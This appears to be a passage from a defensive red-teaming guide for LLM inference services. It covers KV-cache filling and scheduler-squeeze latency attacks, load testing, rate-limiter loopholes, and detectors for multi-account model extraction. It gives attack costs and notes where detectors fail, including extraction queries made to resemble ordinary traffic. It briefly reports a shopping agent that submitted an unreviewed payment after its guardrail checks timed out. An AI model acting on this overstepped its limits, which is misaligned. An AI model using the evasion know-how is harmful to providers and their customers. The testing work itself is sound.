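Whether a longer answer also delays other customers depends on the server. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), lists the relevant factors, including how much slack the system has, whether existing caps cut the extra work short, and whether queues let delays build up.

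In tests by Wang, Fan and colleagues, continuous batching largely shielded other users from the effects of long answers, so their February 2026 attack, Fill and Squeeze, targets the serving software instead. The fill stage occupies the KV cache until the request at the head of the queue doesn't fit. In a first-come, first-served queue, every request behind it waits too, even one small enough to fit. The squeeze stage adds a little more load, so the scheduler has to preempt requests in progress, removing their keys and values from memory and later recomputing them or copying them back. The server repeats work on a long conversation while the attacker pays for only a few tokens.

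They ran the attack on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving package, with one GPU. The table gives other users' average time to first token in seconds. Engorgio, LoopLLM and ExtendAttack are earlier attacks that only lengthen outputs.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
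| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain-text prompts | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

The plain-text version produced the headline increases of 75 times on Qwen and 742 times on Gemma, and an increase of 68 times on the DeepSeek model. Text also arrived more slowly once an answer had begun. On Qwen, the time per output token rose from 35 to 194 milliseconds. No attack in the table cost more than $1.20 per run at the prices the researchers assumed.

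The same table is some evidence against the claim that output-length attacks are harmless to other users. ExtendAttack does not target the scheduler, yet on the DeepSeek model it delayed other users more than the plain-text version of Fill and Squeeze did. It also caused hundreds of preemptions there, whereas Engorgio caused none on any model. Long answers seem to be harmless to others only while the cache has room, so a provider that relies on continuous batching still has to find out how close its ordinary traffic comes to filling the cache.

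The output-length papers also include server experiments, and some report severe damage. Much of the apparent conflict between results comes from differences in the servers tested and the measures used.

| Study | Server | Main measure | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manu and colleagues | No shared server | Length of one answer | Cost of a request |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | Simulation that serves one request at a time | Honest requests completed, share of compute | Lost capacity |
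| Li and colleagues | Small server using the Transformers library | Waiting time, speed and memory | Overload of a basic installation |
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | Eight large GPUs with 25 tasks at once | Tokens, energy and cache use | The bill, and memory other users could need |
| Wang, Fan and colleagues | vLLM with continuous batching | Other users' time to first token | Delay to other customers |

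In a simulation by Liu, Wang and colleagues, replacing 10% of requests with attack prompts halved the number of honest requests completed per minute. The simulated server handled one request at a time, so honest requests had to wait for long answers to finish. This result probably overstates the delay on a modern service that batches requests. Their estimate that attackers took 64.3% of the computing time is more useful to a provider concerned about costs, although batching would change that figure too.

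### Filling the example service's cache

Filling the example service's KV cache once costs about the same with 33 of the largest requests ($0.79) as with 307 typical ones ($0.68), but the largest requests occupy the cache for longer. At 20 milliseconds per output token, a 4,000-token answer takes 80 seconds, while a 300-token answer takes six.

An attacker can keep the cache full by sending about 25 of the largest requests a minute. This costs $0.59 a minute and is well within one account's limit of 60 requests a minute. With typical requests, the attacker would need about 3,070 a minute, which would cost $6.75 a minute and take 52 accounts. These figures assume that every request is already at its full length. If the requests start at different times, many answers are still short at any given moment, so the attacker needs about 30 of the largest requests a minute.

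When customers already occupy 240,000 of the cache's 400,000 tokens, an attacker can keep it full for $0.23 by sending about 10 of the largest requests a minute. Customers send roughly 2,000 requests a minute at that level, so the attack makes up 0.5% of requests but uses 40% of the memory. A load test that raised the attack's share of requests in steps of 10% would pass this point before its first measurement.

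The arithmetic shows the point at which delays could start, but not how long they would be. Ordinary requests finish every few seconds and free their memory, so a cache that is just full may delay users by a fraction of a second. Once demand exceeds the cache's capacity, the delay depends on the scheduler, and the team has to measure it.

### Running the load test

The test uses the replica from the scope, with its realistic background traffic. It has six steps:

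1. **Record a baseline.** The team runs the background traffic alone for an hour and records waiting times, completed requests and failures.
2. **Hold the background fixed.** The same requests arrive at the same times in every run, and attack requests come on top of them.
3. **Raise the attack in steps.** One account sends 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and then 60 of the largest requests a minute, for ten minutes at each rate.
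4. **Measure the other customers.** At every step, the team records the median, 95th and 99th percentiles and maximum of the time to first token and the time per output token, for background requests only.
5. **Count both sides' costs.** The attacker's side is the list price of the requests. The defender's side is machine time, including any machines that automatic scaling adds.
6. **Stop the attack and time the recovery.** The background keeps running until waiting times return to within 10% of the baseline.

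One pass through the six rates takes an hour and costs the simulated attacker $33, which is within the scope's limit of $100 per run. Wang, Fan and colleagues kept the total request rate constant when they varied the share of malicious users, so ordinary traffic fell as the attack grew. That works for comparing attacks, but a real attacker's requests would add to ordinary traffic instead of replacing it.

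The scope's criterion is that at least 5% of other customers' requests wait more than 5 seconds, so it concerns the 95th percentile of wait times. Averages can mislead in either direction. In the plain-text attack on Qwen, the average wait was 11 seconds and the 99th percentile was 400 seconds. LoopLLM on the DeepSeek model produced an average of 1.07 seconds and a 99th percentile of 0.56 seconds, because a very small number of requests waited extremely long, which a team recording only percentiles would have missed.

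A test should count completed requests as well as measure waiting times, because failures can make waiting times look better. If the service drops any request that has waited 30 seconds, no recorded wait can exceed 30 seconds, however bad the attack gets.

Recovery time measures how long an attack continues to affect users after it stops. Suppose 3,000 ordinary requests are waiting when the attack stops. If the service can finish 2,500 requests a minute and 2,000 new ones arrive each minute, the queue shrinks by 500 a minute and takes six minutes to clear. A service that normally runs near full capacity could need an hour. An attacker might then pay for a few minutes of traffic and cause much longer disruption, so the amplification factor should include the cost of the recovery period.

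### Testing the defences

To test a defence, the team repeats the same steps with it on and off. The background traffic has to include legitimate long requests, such as summarising a contract or solving a hard problem, because most of these defences restrict requests that look similar.

#### Output caps

Liu, Wang and colleagues varied the maximum length of a response in their simulation, with attack prompts as 10% of requests.

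| Cap on each response | Fall in honest requests completed | Attackers' share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 tokens | 34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 tokens | 49.8% | 64.3% |

Tighter caps on answer length helped, but even the tightest left attackers with more than a quarter of the machine's capacity. Caps worked less well on Li and colleagues' small server, where the attack still slowed the service at 256 tokens. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept the service stable, and few customers would accept answers that short.

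On the example service, reducing the output cap from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 raises the number of the largest requests that fit in the cache only from 33 to 44, because their prompts take up most of the space. The lower cap works by shortening the time that requests hold memory. Each request now finishes in 20 seconds, so the attacker has to send 132 a minute to keep the cache full, more than twice what one account may send. The lower cap also cuts off every answer to a legitimate user that is longer than 1,000 tokens, and the team should report how many of those the background traffic contained.

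#### Reasoning and run budgets

Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters an expensive stage from limits on the results that leave it. A cap that counts only the visible answer is the second kind, so it leaves hidden reasoning unlimited. A reasoning budget limits that too, but it is hard to set. On DeepSeek-R1, the attack prompts of Liu, Wang and colleagues produced only 19% more tokens than contest mathematics did, so a budget tight enough to stop the attack would also interrupt many legitimate solutions. Kumar and colleagues point out that customers can then pay for an incomplete or empty answer. The team can measure how a budget affects legitimate answers by scoring the model on hard tasks at each candidate budget.

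Detecting the attack would avoid that drawback for honest users, but current detectors do poorly. Liu, Wang and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model that judged both prompts and the start of answers. The combination caught 1.6% of the attack prompts. Li and colleagues tried stopping repetitive answers, which delayed their server's collapse by a few dozen prompts but slowed the server even before the attack took effect.

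An agent needs a budget for the whole run, covering the number of calls, the total tokens and the money spent, because a tool-call loop can stay within every limit on a single answer. A guardrail also needs a time limit, and a rule for what the agent does when a check times out. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested two rules, proceeding and blocking the action, on ten shopping tasks with a limit of 30 seconds per check. When the agent could proceed after a timeout, it completed six tasks, but in one of them it submitted a payment after ten checks had timed out. When a timeout blocked the action, the agent completed three tasks, compared with five without an attack. Ten tasks are too few to compare the completion rates closely, but the unreviewed payment is a clear failure. A provider could reasonably block payments on timeout and allow harmless actions such as scrolling.

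#### Admission control

Admission control decides whether a request may start. It needs to limit the memory each customer can hold, not only the number of requests, because 25 requests a minute can fill the example service's cache. Wang, Fan and colleagues expect a memory quota to stop a single customer from filling the cache if the quota is low enough and the provider applies it to the person or company behind the accounts. If the quota applies to each account separately, an attacker can still fill the cache by using more accounts.

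Suppose the example service gives each account at most 40,000 tokens of cache, a tenth of the total. An account can then run three of the largest requests at a time. Filling an idle cache takes 11 accounts instead of one, and filling what the background traffic leaves free takes five. An honest customer with 100 long documents can also process only three at a time, so the job takes about 45 minutes. Without the quota, it would take about five minutes on an otherwise idle service. A provider can reduce this delay by enforcing the quota only when the cache is nearly full, but the team then has to test how quickly the quota takes effect.

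#### Fair scheduling

A scheduler can also start every request and divide the machine's time among them. Li and colleagues tested one that pauses a request after a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, and sends it to the back of the queue. It kept a server with eight accelerators available while a single attacker sent ten prompts a minute. The same attack had eventually brought the server down when repetition detection was the only defence. However, the scheduler frequently interrupted long answers to legitimate users. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, an answer of 4,000 tokens would stop three times and might wait each time. They also warn that several attackers at once could still congest the queue.

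Wang, Fan and colleagues suggest unblocking the queue by letting small requests pass one that doesn't fit. But if small requests can always go first, a customer with a long document may wait indefinitely during busy periods. The test should therefore report the longest wait for any long job from an honest customer, separately from the percentiles for all requests.

*Token Latency Fairness* (2026) defines a service as fair if sharing the machine delays each token by no more than a fixed amount, $\delta$, compared with running the same customer's requests alone. Its scheduler, FairInference, limited sudden delays to individual tokens while keeping throughput comparably high. To test such a guarantee, a team runs one customer's traffic alone on the replica, runs it again during the attack, and checks whether any token's extra delay exceeds $\delta$. The team should test short and long requests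 separately, because a scheduler could meet the limit for short requests at the expense of long ones.

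## Automating the search for gaps in rate limits and quotas

A limiter enforces rate limits and quotas by counting each customer's use and refusing requests above a maximum. An unusual order of requests might get past it, but there are too many possible orders to try by hand. A team can write the intended limits as precise statements and have a program search for sequences of requests that break them.

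### How limiters count

Guan (2026) compares the common algorithms in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*. A fixed window counts requests in each clock minute and resets to zero at the next. It needs little memory, but an account limited to 60 requests a minute can send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next.

A sliding window prevents this by storing the time of every recent request and counting those from the past 60 seconds, but it uses more memory than a fixed window. For a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, Guan calculates that a sliding window needs 800 megabytes and a fixed one needs 16.

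A token bucket gives each account a store of credits (the "tokens" in its name, which have nothing to do with pieces of text). The store refills at a steady rate, and every request takes some out. When a request of cost $c$ arrives, the limiter first updates the balance $b$:

$$b \leftarrow \min(B,\; b + r\,\Delta t)$$

Here $B$ is the most the bucket can hold, $r$ is the refill rate and $\Delta t$ is the time since the last update. If $b \ge c$, the limiter accepts the request and subtracts $c$ from $b$; otherwise it refuses the request.

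If a token bucket holds up to $B$ credits and gains $r$ credits a second, an account can use at most $B + rT$ credits over any $T$ seconds. With $B = 60$, $r = 1$ and one credit per request, the account can make 120 requests in the first minute, as many as the fixed window allows. A bucket that holds one credit allows only 61, but it rejects four of the requests when a customer's web page sends five at once. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the documentation for its API, describes a token bucket and warns that the service might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

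### What a limit counts, and for whom

| Quantity | What the limit restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | The number of answers | The size of each request |
| Tokens per minute | Most of the computation | How long requests hold memory |
| Concurrent requests | How many run at once | Their size, and the total over a day |
| KV cache held | Memory | The total over a day |
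| Money per day or month | The total bill | Short bursts, and free use |

On the example service, 60 of the largest requests a minute can produce 240,000 output tokens, while 60 typical requests produce 18,000. A limit of 18,000 output tokens a minute would not affect typical use but would cut the largest requests to between four and five a minute. Token limits also leave a gap, because they treat all tokens alike even though two requests can differ tenfold in machine time and memory. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) points this out and proposes giving each customer an allowance of tokens per second, KV cache and concurrent requests.

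The provider also has to choose which usage to count together. A limit on each API key does little if customers can create keys freely, and a limit on each account gives an organisation with ten accounts ten times the quota. Anthropic sets its limits per organisation, and OpenAI sets them per organisation and per project. Grouping by payment method catches someone who opens several organisations with one card, but it also groups university departments that share a card. A limit on the whole service protects the servers, but an attacker who uses it up blocks all other customers.

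Separate limits can add up to more than the provider intended. In Anthropic's lowest published set of standard limits, no model may generate more than 400,000 output tokens a minute for one organisation, but the limits for all the listed models total 3.4 million. A monthly spending cap across all models limits their combined use.

### Writing the policy as statements

For the example service, suppose the provider wants to limit each organisation to $100 a day. The policy might then contain these statements:

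1. No organisation spends more than $100 in a day by any route.
2. No account starts more than 60 requests in any 60 seconds.
3. No account holds more than 40,000 tokens of KV cache at any moment.
4. Every token the model processes appears in exactly one account's total.
5. The service accepts every request that is within all its limits.

The fifth statement is there because a limiter that refused everything would satisfy the first three.

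Writing the statements exposes ambiguities before any test runs. "A day" could mean a calendar day or any 24 hours. If it means a calendar day, an organisation could spend $200 in the minutes around midnight. Real spending caps also allow this. Anthropic restores access at midnight UTC on the first of the month, so an organisation with a $500 cap could spend $1,000 around the reset.

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict how fast usage may grow, and can refuse requests from a customer who is well within their published token and request limits. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. The fifth statement would therefore be false for both companies if it covered only the published token and request limits.

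A test should read the limits from the service's configuration because they change. In May 2026, *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, recorded a limit of 50 requests a minute for Anthropic's first tier. The lowest standard limit for any model on Anthropic's page is now 1,000 requests a minute.

### Searching for a sequence that breaks a statement

The easiest search to run tries values on either side of each limit, such as the 60th and 61st requests, an input of 8,001 tokens, or a request that starts just before midnight and ends after it. Random sequences of sends, waits, cancellations and retries also test orders that nobody planned.

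Property-based testing adds structure to the random search. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that produces valid inputs and an oracle that checks whether the property held for each. When the property fails, the tool shrinks the input by removing whatever it can while the failure remains, so engineers may have to study only five requests instead of 50.

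This pseudocode tests the first statement on a simulated limiter. The cap is only ten cents, so that short sequences can reach it.

```
CAP = 0.10          # dollars per organisation per day

repeat 10,000 times:
    actions = random list of 1 to 20 actions, chosen from:
        send(account, route, input_tokens, max_output)
        cancel(request)
        retry(request)
        wait(seconds)
    if breaks_cap(actions):
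        print shrink(actions, breaks_cap)
        stop

function breaks_cap(actions):
    service = new_simulator(daily_cap = CAP)   # one organisation
    for each action in actions:
        service.run(action)
    service.run_until_idle()
    for each day in service.days:
        if price(service.tokens_computed(day)) > CAP:
            return true
    return false
```

The check uses the tokens the simulated model computed, because the limiter's record could contain the error the test is meant to detect. Suppose the limiter compares recorded spending with the cap when a request arrives, but records the cost only when the answer ends. The search would soon find five of the largest requests with no wait between them. All five pass because recorded spending is still zero, and together they cost $0.12.

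A simulator can simulate a day in a fraction of a second, but it relies on its developers' assumptions about the service, so the team should repeat every failing sequence on the replica before reporting it.

#### Exhaustive and guided search

Random testing can miss a rare sequence. Model checking avoids this by exploring every state of a small abstract version of the limiter. Three requests, each in one of four stages and one of two regions, have 8³ = 512 combinations, but twenty have about a billion billion, so the method suits small cases. *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on software for coordinating AI agents, reports exhaustive checking only up to size four and a proof about the abstract algorithm for larger cases. It also notes that the databases TigerBeetle and FoundationDB instead use deterministic simulation, which runs the real code with a controlled clock, network and set of failures so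 that engineers can replay any failing run exactly.

Guided search focuses on promising request sequences. One method scores each sequence by how close it brought spending to the cap, keeps the best and alters them slightly. The starting sequences can come from real traffic. *Log-based, Business-aware REST API Testing* (2026) describes a tool that takes related requests from historical logs, fills in missing steps and then mutates them. Another tool, RESTler, builds sequences one call at a time, according to *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation* (2025).

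#### Having a model write the tests

Language models can now write much of this test code. Naziri and colleagues had AI agents test ten programs, including the serving packages vLLM and SGLang, and reported 180 bugs. Developers had confirmed 109 of them, including 44 that other people had already reported. Of the 180, 24 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions, and the rest were wrong results. A faulty limiter would usually produce wrong results too, since a service that undercounts tokens keeps running normally. People still have to check what the agents find, because only nine of 30 sampled test failures from the better of the two tools were real faults.

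*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what such agents miss by planting 365 faults in Python libraries. The best agent found 83% of them. Across eight models, the average was 66% for the simplest faults and 51% for those that involve several calls, as most limiter faults do. Agents often missed a fault because their tests filtered out the inputs that would have triggered it, or used ranges of values that never reached it. A generator that always waits for one answer before sending the next request would miss the five-request failure in the same way.

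The number of faults a model finds also depends on its instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 found 39% of the faults when asked only to write a failing test, because it usually stopped after the first. It found 81% when told to use property-based testing and cover the whole specification. An agent testing a limiter should therefore be given the full list of statements and told to test each one.

If a search finds no gaps, the team needs to know whether it could have found one. The team can use mutation testing, which means planting faults in a copy of the limiter, such as a counter that resets when a region restarts, and seeing how many the search catches. *RESTestBench* (2026) calls mutation testing a better indication of a test suite's quality than code coverage or crash counts.

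### Defects to check for

#### Charges fixed before the output length is known

A limiter has to accept or refuse a request before anyone knows how long the answer will be. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* describes a service that deducts the input plus the customer's chosen maximum output from the quota at the start, adjusts the deduction as the answer grows, and finalizes it at the end. For many models, the final deduction counts each output token several times, up to 15, while the initial deduction counts it once. In one of AWS's examples, a request reserves 5,250 tokens and finally uses 9,000. With a quota of 90,000, 17 such requests could start together and use 153,000. AWS bills only for actual tokens, so the overshoot affects capacity, not the customer's bill.

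Reserving too many tokens per request can instead exhaust a quota with little actual use. If a customer of Claude Sonnet on Bedrock sets no maximum, the service assumes 64,000 output tokens. According to AWS's *TPM RPM quota monitoring dashboard for Amazon Bedrock*, a request with 1,000 input tokens then holds 65,000 tokens of quota, even if the answer uses only 100. Three such requests would nearly exhaust a quota of 200,000.

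Anthropic ignores the maximum stated in a request and counts output tokens as the model produces them. This avoids reserving more quota than an answer uses, but many long answers can start before their output counts toward the limit. The team should test what happens to answers in progress when the limit is reached. On one Bedrock endpoint, generation stops, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*.

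Tests should also cover how the service estimates token use. OpenAI counts toward the rate limit the larger of the stated maximum and an estimate based on the number of characters in the request. Read literally, this rule counts a request with 8,000 input tokens and a maximum of 4,000 output tokens as about 8,000, although it may use 12,000. The generator should include code and several languages, because character counts are a poor guide to token counts in such text. It should also include questions that cause long hidden reasoning, to confirm that those tokens count toward the limit.

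#### Cancelled and retried requests

When a customer disconnects, the model may keep generating. The team has to check whether the computation stops and whether the service charges the account for the work already done. If a program retries after an interrupted stream, the service may generate the same answer twice, and both attempts should count toward the account's total usage.

Retries can also multiply by accident. If an application tries a call six times and its software library makes three attempts each time, a call that keeps failing produces 18 requests. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards the per-minute limit, so the retries themselves may keep the customer locked out.

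Limits on concurrent requests have a related problem. Guan's version adds each request to a list when it arrives and removes it when it completes. It also drops entries older than a set time, so crashed requests don't hold a place forever. If that time were 60 seconds, the example service's 80-second answers would stop counting toward the limit while they still held memory.

#### Counters out of step

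Two requests that arrive together can both read a counter at 31 and both write back 32, so the limiter misses one request. Reading and updating the counter in a single uninterruptible step prevents this within one database, but counts can still be lost when copies of the database lose contact with each other, or when the main copy fails before passing on its latest counts. Guan accepts these losses because missing a few counts does less harm than refusing all traffic. That is reasonable for a per-minute limit, but a provider might want a stricter rule for a daily spending cap.

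Providers can also keep separate counters for each region on purpose. If the example service ran in three regions with a full limit in each, one account could send 180 requests and receive 720,000 output tokens a minute. Giving each region a third of the limit would keep the total at the intended level, but customers who use only one region would lose two thirds of their allowance.

#### Separate routes

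Batch processing, in which customers submit many requests and collect the answers later, usually has its own limits. The delay matters little for extraction, which is rarely urgent. A single batch on Anthropic's service can hold 100,000 requests, twice the query budget in the example scope. Agents and a faster serving mode also have separate limits. Anthropic warns that a spending limit on an organisation's default workspace may not count or stop some agent sessions, although the organisation's overall limit still covers them.

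Customers often can't see how a service counted a particular request, but a test can reveal this. The test uses up all but one unit of an allowance, sends the request by another route, then sends an ordinary request. If the service accepts the ordinary request, the two routes probably have separate counters. Naziri and colleagues describe an AI-written test that applied the same method to a job scheduler, filling the program to its limit of 1,000 settings to learn how it classified the next line.

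#### Older endpoints and partner platforms

The same model can have different limits depending on where customers reach it. Amazon Bedrock has two endpoints with independent quotas for the same model, and one of them has no request limit. On the other endpoint, some models have only token quotas, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*. Customers who use Claude through AWS don't move up to higher tiers automatically, unlike Anthropic's direct customers, according to AWS's *Rate limits*.

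These differences are documented choices, and a provider may accept the total usage they allow. The test checks whether that total, across all routes, still satisfies the policy. The team should take its list of routes from the gateway's live configuration, since a forgotten endpoint is unlikely to appear in the documentation.

### What per-account limits can do

Even a limiter without defects limits only what the provider tells it to count. With $N$ exchanges, $A$ accounts and $r$ requests a minute for each account, a campaign takes

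$$\text{days} = \frac{N}{1440\, r A}$$

A single account on the example service would need about 150 days to complete 13 million exchanges, the size of one campaign disclosed in 2026, while a hundred accounts would need a day and a half. The answers would cost $28,600 in either case if the requests are of typical size.

A spending cap for each account has the same weakness. With a cap of $500 a month, one account would take 58 months to buy those answers, but 100 accounts splitting the purchase would spend only $286 each.

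Per-account limits can limit the damage from a single customer, whether the cause is malice, a stolen key or a program stuck in a loop. They can also make an attacker obtain more accounts, which takes effort and gives the provider more activity to notice. But they can't limit a campaign's total usage, because the attacker chooses how many accounts to use. To limit that total, the provider needs a way to link the accounts, for example by their behaviour.

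### Measuring the cost to legitimate heavy users

The team can measure how many accounts a tighter rule would refuse by replaying a month of real request logs through the simulated limiter. In this table, the counts of honest accounts are invented, while the other figures follow from the example service's limits and prices. Each new rule applies on top of the current one.

| Rule for each account | Time for 100 accounts to collect 13 million typical answers | Largest requests one account can send | Honest accounts refused at least once, of 20,000 |
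|---|---|---|---|
| 60 requests a minute (current) | 1.5 days | 60 a minute | 20 |
| 18,000 output tokens a minute | 1.5 days | 4.5 a minute | 300 |
| 10 requests a minute | 9 days | 10 a minute | 1,200 |
| $5 a day | 57 days | 208 a day, at up to 60 a minute | 500 |
| 1,000 requests a day | 130 days | 1,000 a day, at up to 60 a minute | 900 |

The output-token limit would protect the KV cache with fairly little disruption to customers, but it would not slow the collection of typical answers. The limit of 1,000 requests a day slows extraction most. An attacker who wanted to finish in a day and a half would need about 8,700 accounts instead of 100. But this limit would also refuse 900 honest accounts, and heavy users are often the customers who pay most. On these figures, the $5 cap would be a better first choice against extraction, because it interrupts fewer customers than the limit of ten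 requests a minute and slows the campaign six times as much.

Besides counting refused accounts, the team should report their share of revenue and how long each refusal lasts, since a customer-support chatbot can't wait an hour the way an overnight job can. The replay may understate the harm to customers, because logs from the old limits omit requests that customers held back to stay within them, and refused customers may retry. Some of the heaviest accounts presumed honest may be extractors, so someone should review a sample before the provider loosens a rule to accommodate them.

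Providers ease the burden of rate limits by raising them for established customers. OpenAI does so automatically as an organisation buys more credit, and Anthropic's monthly caps rise from $500 on its Start tier to $200,000 on its Scale tier. A patient attacker can also earn or buy a higher tier, so the search should include the actions that move an account between tiers.

Another option is to tighten limits only when the service is short of capacity. Cunningham tested this on a small server that could handle 16 requests at a time while customers wanted 22. His system refused 47% of the low-priority requests during the overload. For protected customers, the 99th percentile of the time to first token stayed below 1.2 seconds, compared with more than 19 seconds when the server accepted everything. The low-priority customer regained its share as soon as demand fell. Cunningham didn't run ordinary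 token limits for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much his system improves on them. Such a rule would spare heavy users when demand is low, but it also wouldn't limit extraction at those times.

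## Testing whether extraction traffic would be noticed

Limits on each account can't stop an extraction campaign that uses many accounts, so the provider also has to notice the campaign and act while it is still running. The red team tests this by sending extraction traffic and checking whether the provider notices and responds in time. The team also has to measure how many honest customers set off the same alarms.

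### Why a single query reveals so little

Extraction queries often come from the same sources as ordinary ones, such as encyclopaedia text, public question sets or the standard questions of a profession. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested two methods that rate how unusual each query is on its own. A method's score was how often it rated a random extraction query as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so guessing would score 50%. One method, DATE, scored 49.5%. The other, based on Mahalanobis distance (how far a query lies from the centre of ordinary traffic), scored 70.1%, although it had scored above 97% at spotting out-of-place requests in its original tests.

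Evidence of extraction comes from the pattern across many queries. In February 2026, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. An analyst might send this prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest extraction.

### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary use

The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong propose judges a window, meaning a batch of queries from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. It converts each query into an embedding, then compares the window with a batch of past ordinary queries, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In words, it is the average similarity between queries within the ordinary batch, plus the average similarity within the window, minus twice the average similarity between the two. In symbols,

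$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are the ordinary queries, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are those in the window, and $k$ is a similarity score that is 1 for identical meanings and close to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. Queries in a window of ordinary traffic then have an average similarity of 0.30 both to one another and to the ordinary batch, so the result is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. Extraction queries on one subject might have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.25 to the ordinary batch, which gives 0.30 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.30.

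Two batches of ordinary traffic also differ a little by chance, so the detector needs a threshold. Liu, Guo and Dong compared pairs of ordinary batches 1,000 times and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the results fell below. This requires no examples of attacks. The false positive rate (the share of harmless windows flagged) should then be about 5%, and it was 5.3% when the detector compared each window with a single ordinary batch. Averaging over 20 batches removed much of the chance variation and lowered the rate to 0.3%.

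### PRADA and SEAT

Two older detectors look for patterns within an account's queries. PRADA measures the distance from each query to its nearest neighbour and checks whether those distances follow the bell curve expected of ordinary use. SEAT counts pairs of very similar queries, because an extractor often sends many variations on one input.

PRADA and SEAT were both built for image classifiers, and neither transfers well to text. Each identifies attackers about as well as choosing accounts at random would. With its original decision rule, PRADA flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers. SEAT flagged 14.3% of harmless users and 15.0% of attackers.

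Liu, Guo and Dong then adapted the older methods to use the same windows and embeddings as their own detector. They used windows of 1,500 queries and 14 pairings of an attack with a set of ordinary queries. The table shows the percentage of windows flagged at each share of attacker queries.

| Detector | No attack | 5% attack | 10% attack | 25% attack | All attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
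| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

Mahalanobis distance finds more of the most diluted attacks, but it flags one harmless window in seven.

Detecting diluted attacks also requires large windows. On five of the pairings, MMD caught 74.4% of windows with 5% attack traffic when each window held 1,500 queries, but only 1.2% when each held 100. A window of 100 contains five attack queries, too few to shift the average.

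In a test on film review classification, an attacker who chose queries to resemble ordinary traffic lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to 70%. Choosing queries this way also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 76% to 67%. The test covered one small task, and Liu, Guo and Dong expect that stronger adaptive attackers could do better.

### Why the same detector scored 100% and 0%

In their October 2026 benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested the three detectors again with batches of 50 queries. They set the thresholds on 16 batches of harmless traffic, counted false alarms on four more, and ran the detectors on 20 batches from each attack.

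| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Harmless batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

MMD missed every SeqKD batch, even though they contained only attack queries. The smaller batch size is probably not the main reason, since MMD caught every QEDKS batch at the same size and, in June, nearly all undiluted attacks with windows of 100. The source of the queries explains more, because QEDKS generates its own, while most of SeqKD's are real chat requests and so look like customers' requests. When an attacker's queries have the same distribution as the customers', MMD is zero on average, and a larger window doesn't help.

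The June attackers, by contrast, often sent text derived from Wikipedia to models whose ordinary traffic was film reviews or news. Such attack traffic is easier to distinguish than it would be on most general-purpose services. A team should therefore test its detector with at least one attack that uses real customer-style prompts, because a perfect score against generated prompts covers only the easier part of the test.

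The benchmark's false positive rates are too coarse to use. With four harmless batches, the rate can only change in steps of 25 percentage points, and a detector that wrongly flags a fifth of all harmless batches would still flag none of the four 41% of the time.

### When honest traffic is narrow or automated

The June rate of 0.3% is much better evidence, but Liu, Guo and Dong measured it on harmless windows drawn at random from the same collection as the reference batches. A real account's traffic isn't a random sample of the service's traffic. One customer might sort invoices all day with a single template, and another might send thousands of exam questions to check its own product. Neither study measured how often a detector flags such customers when the reference is the service's general traffic.

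An experiment on contaminated reference data suggests it could happen often. Liu, Guo and Dong mixed attack queries into the supposedly ordinary reference data and recalculated the threshold.

| Attack queries in the reference | Harmless windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack flagged | Windows with 10% attack flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
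| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 5% of the reference queries were unusual, the detector flagged most harmless windows because they lacked those queries. It responds to any difference in the mix of queries, harmful or not. A legitimate invoice-sorting job that makes up a tenth of a window could therefore trigger the detector about as reliably as an attack of the same size, if its prompts differ as much from ordinary ones.

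SEAT caught many more attacks when it flagged windows with unusually few similar pairs as well as those with unusually many, so text extraction can be either more varied or more repetitive than normal use. Flagging repetitive traffic could also catch legitimate automated jobs that use a fixed template.

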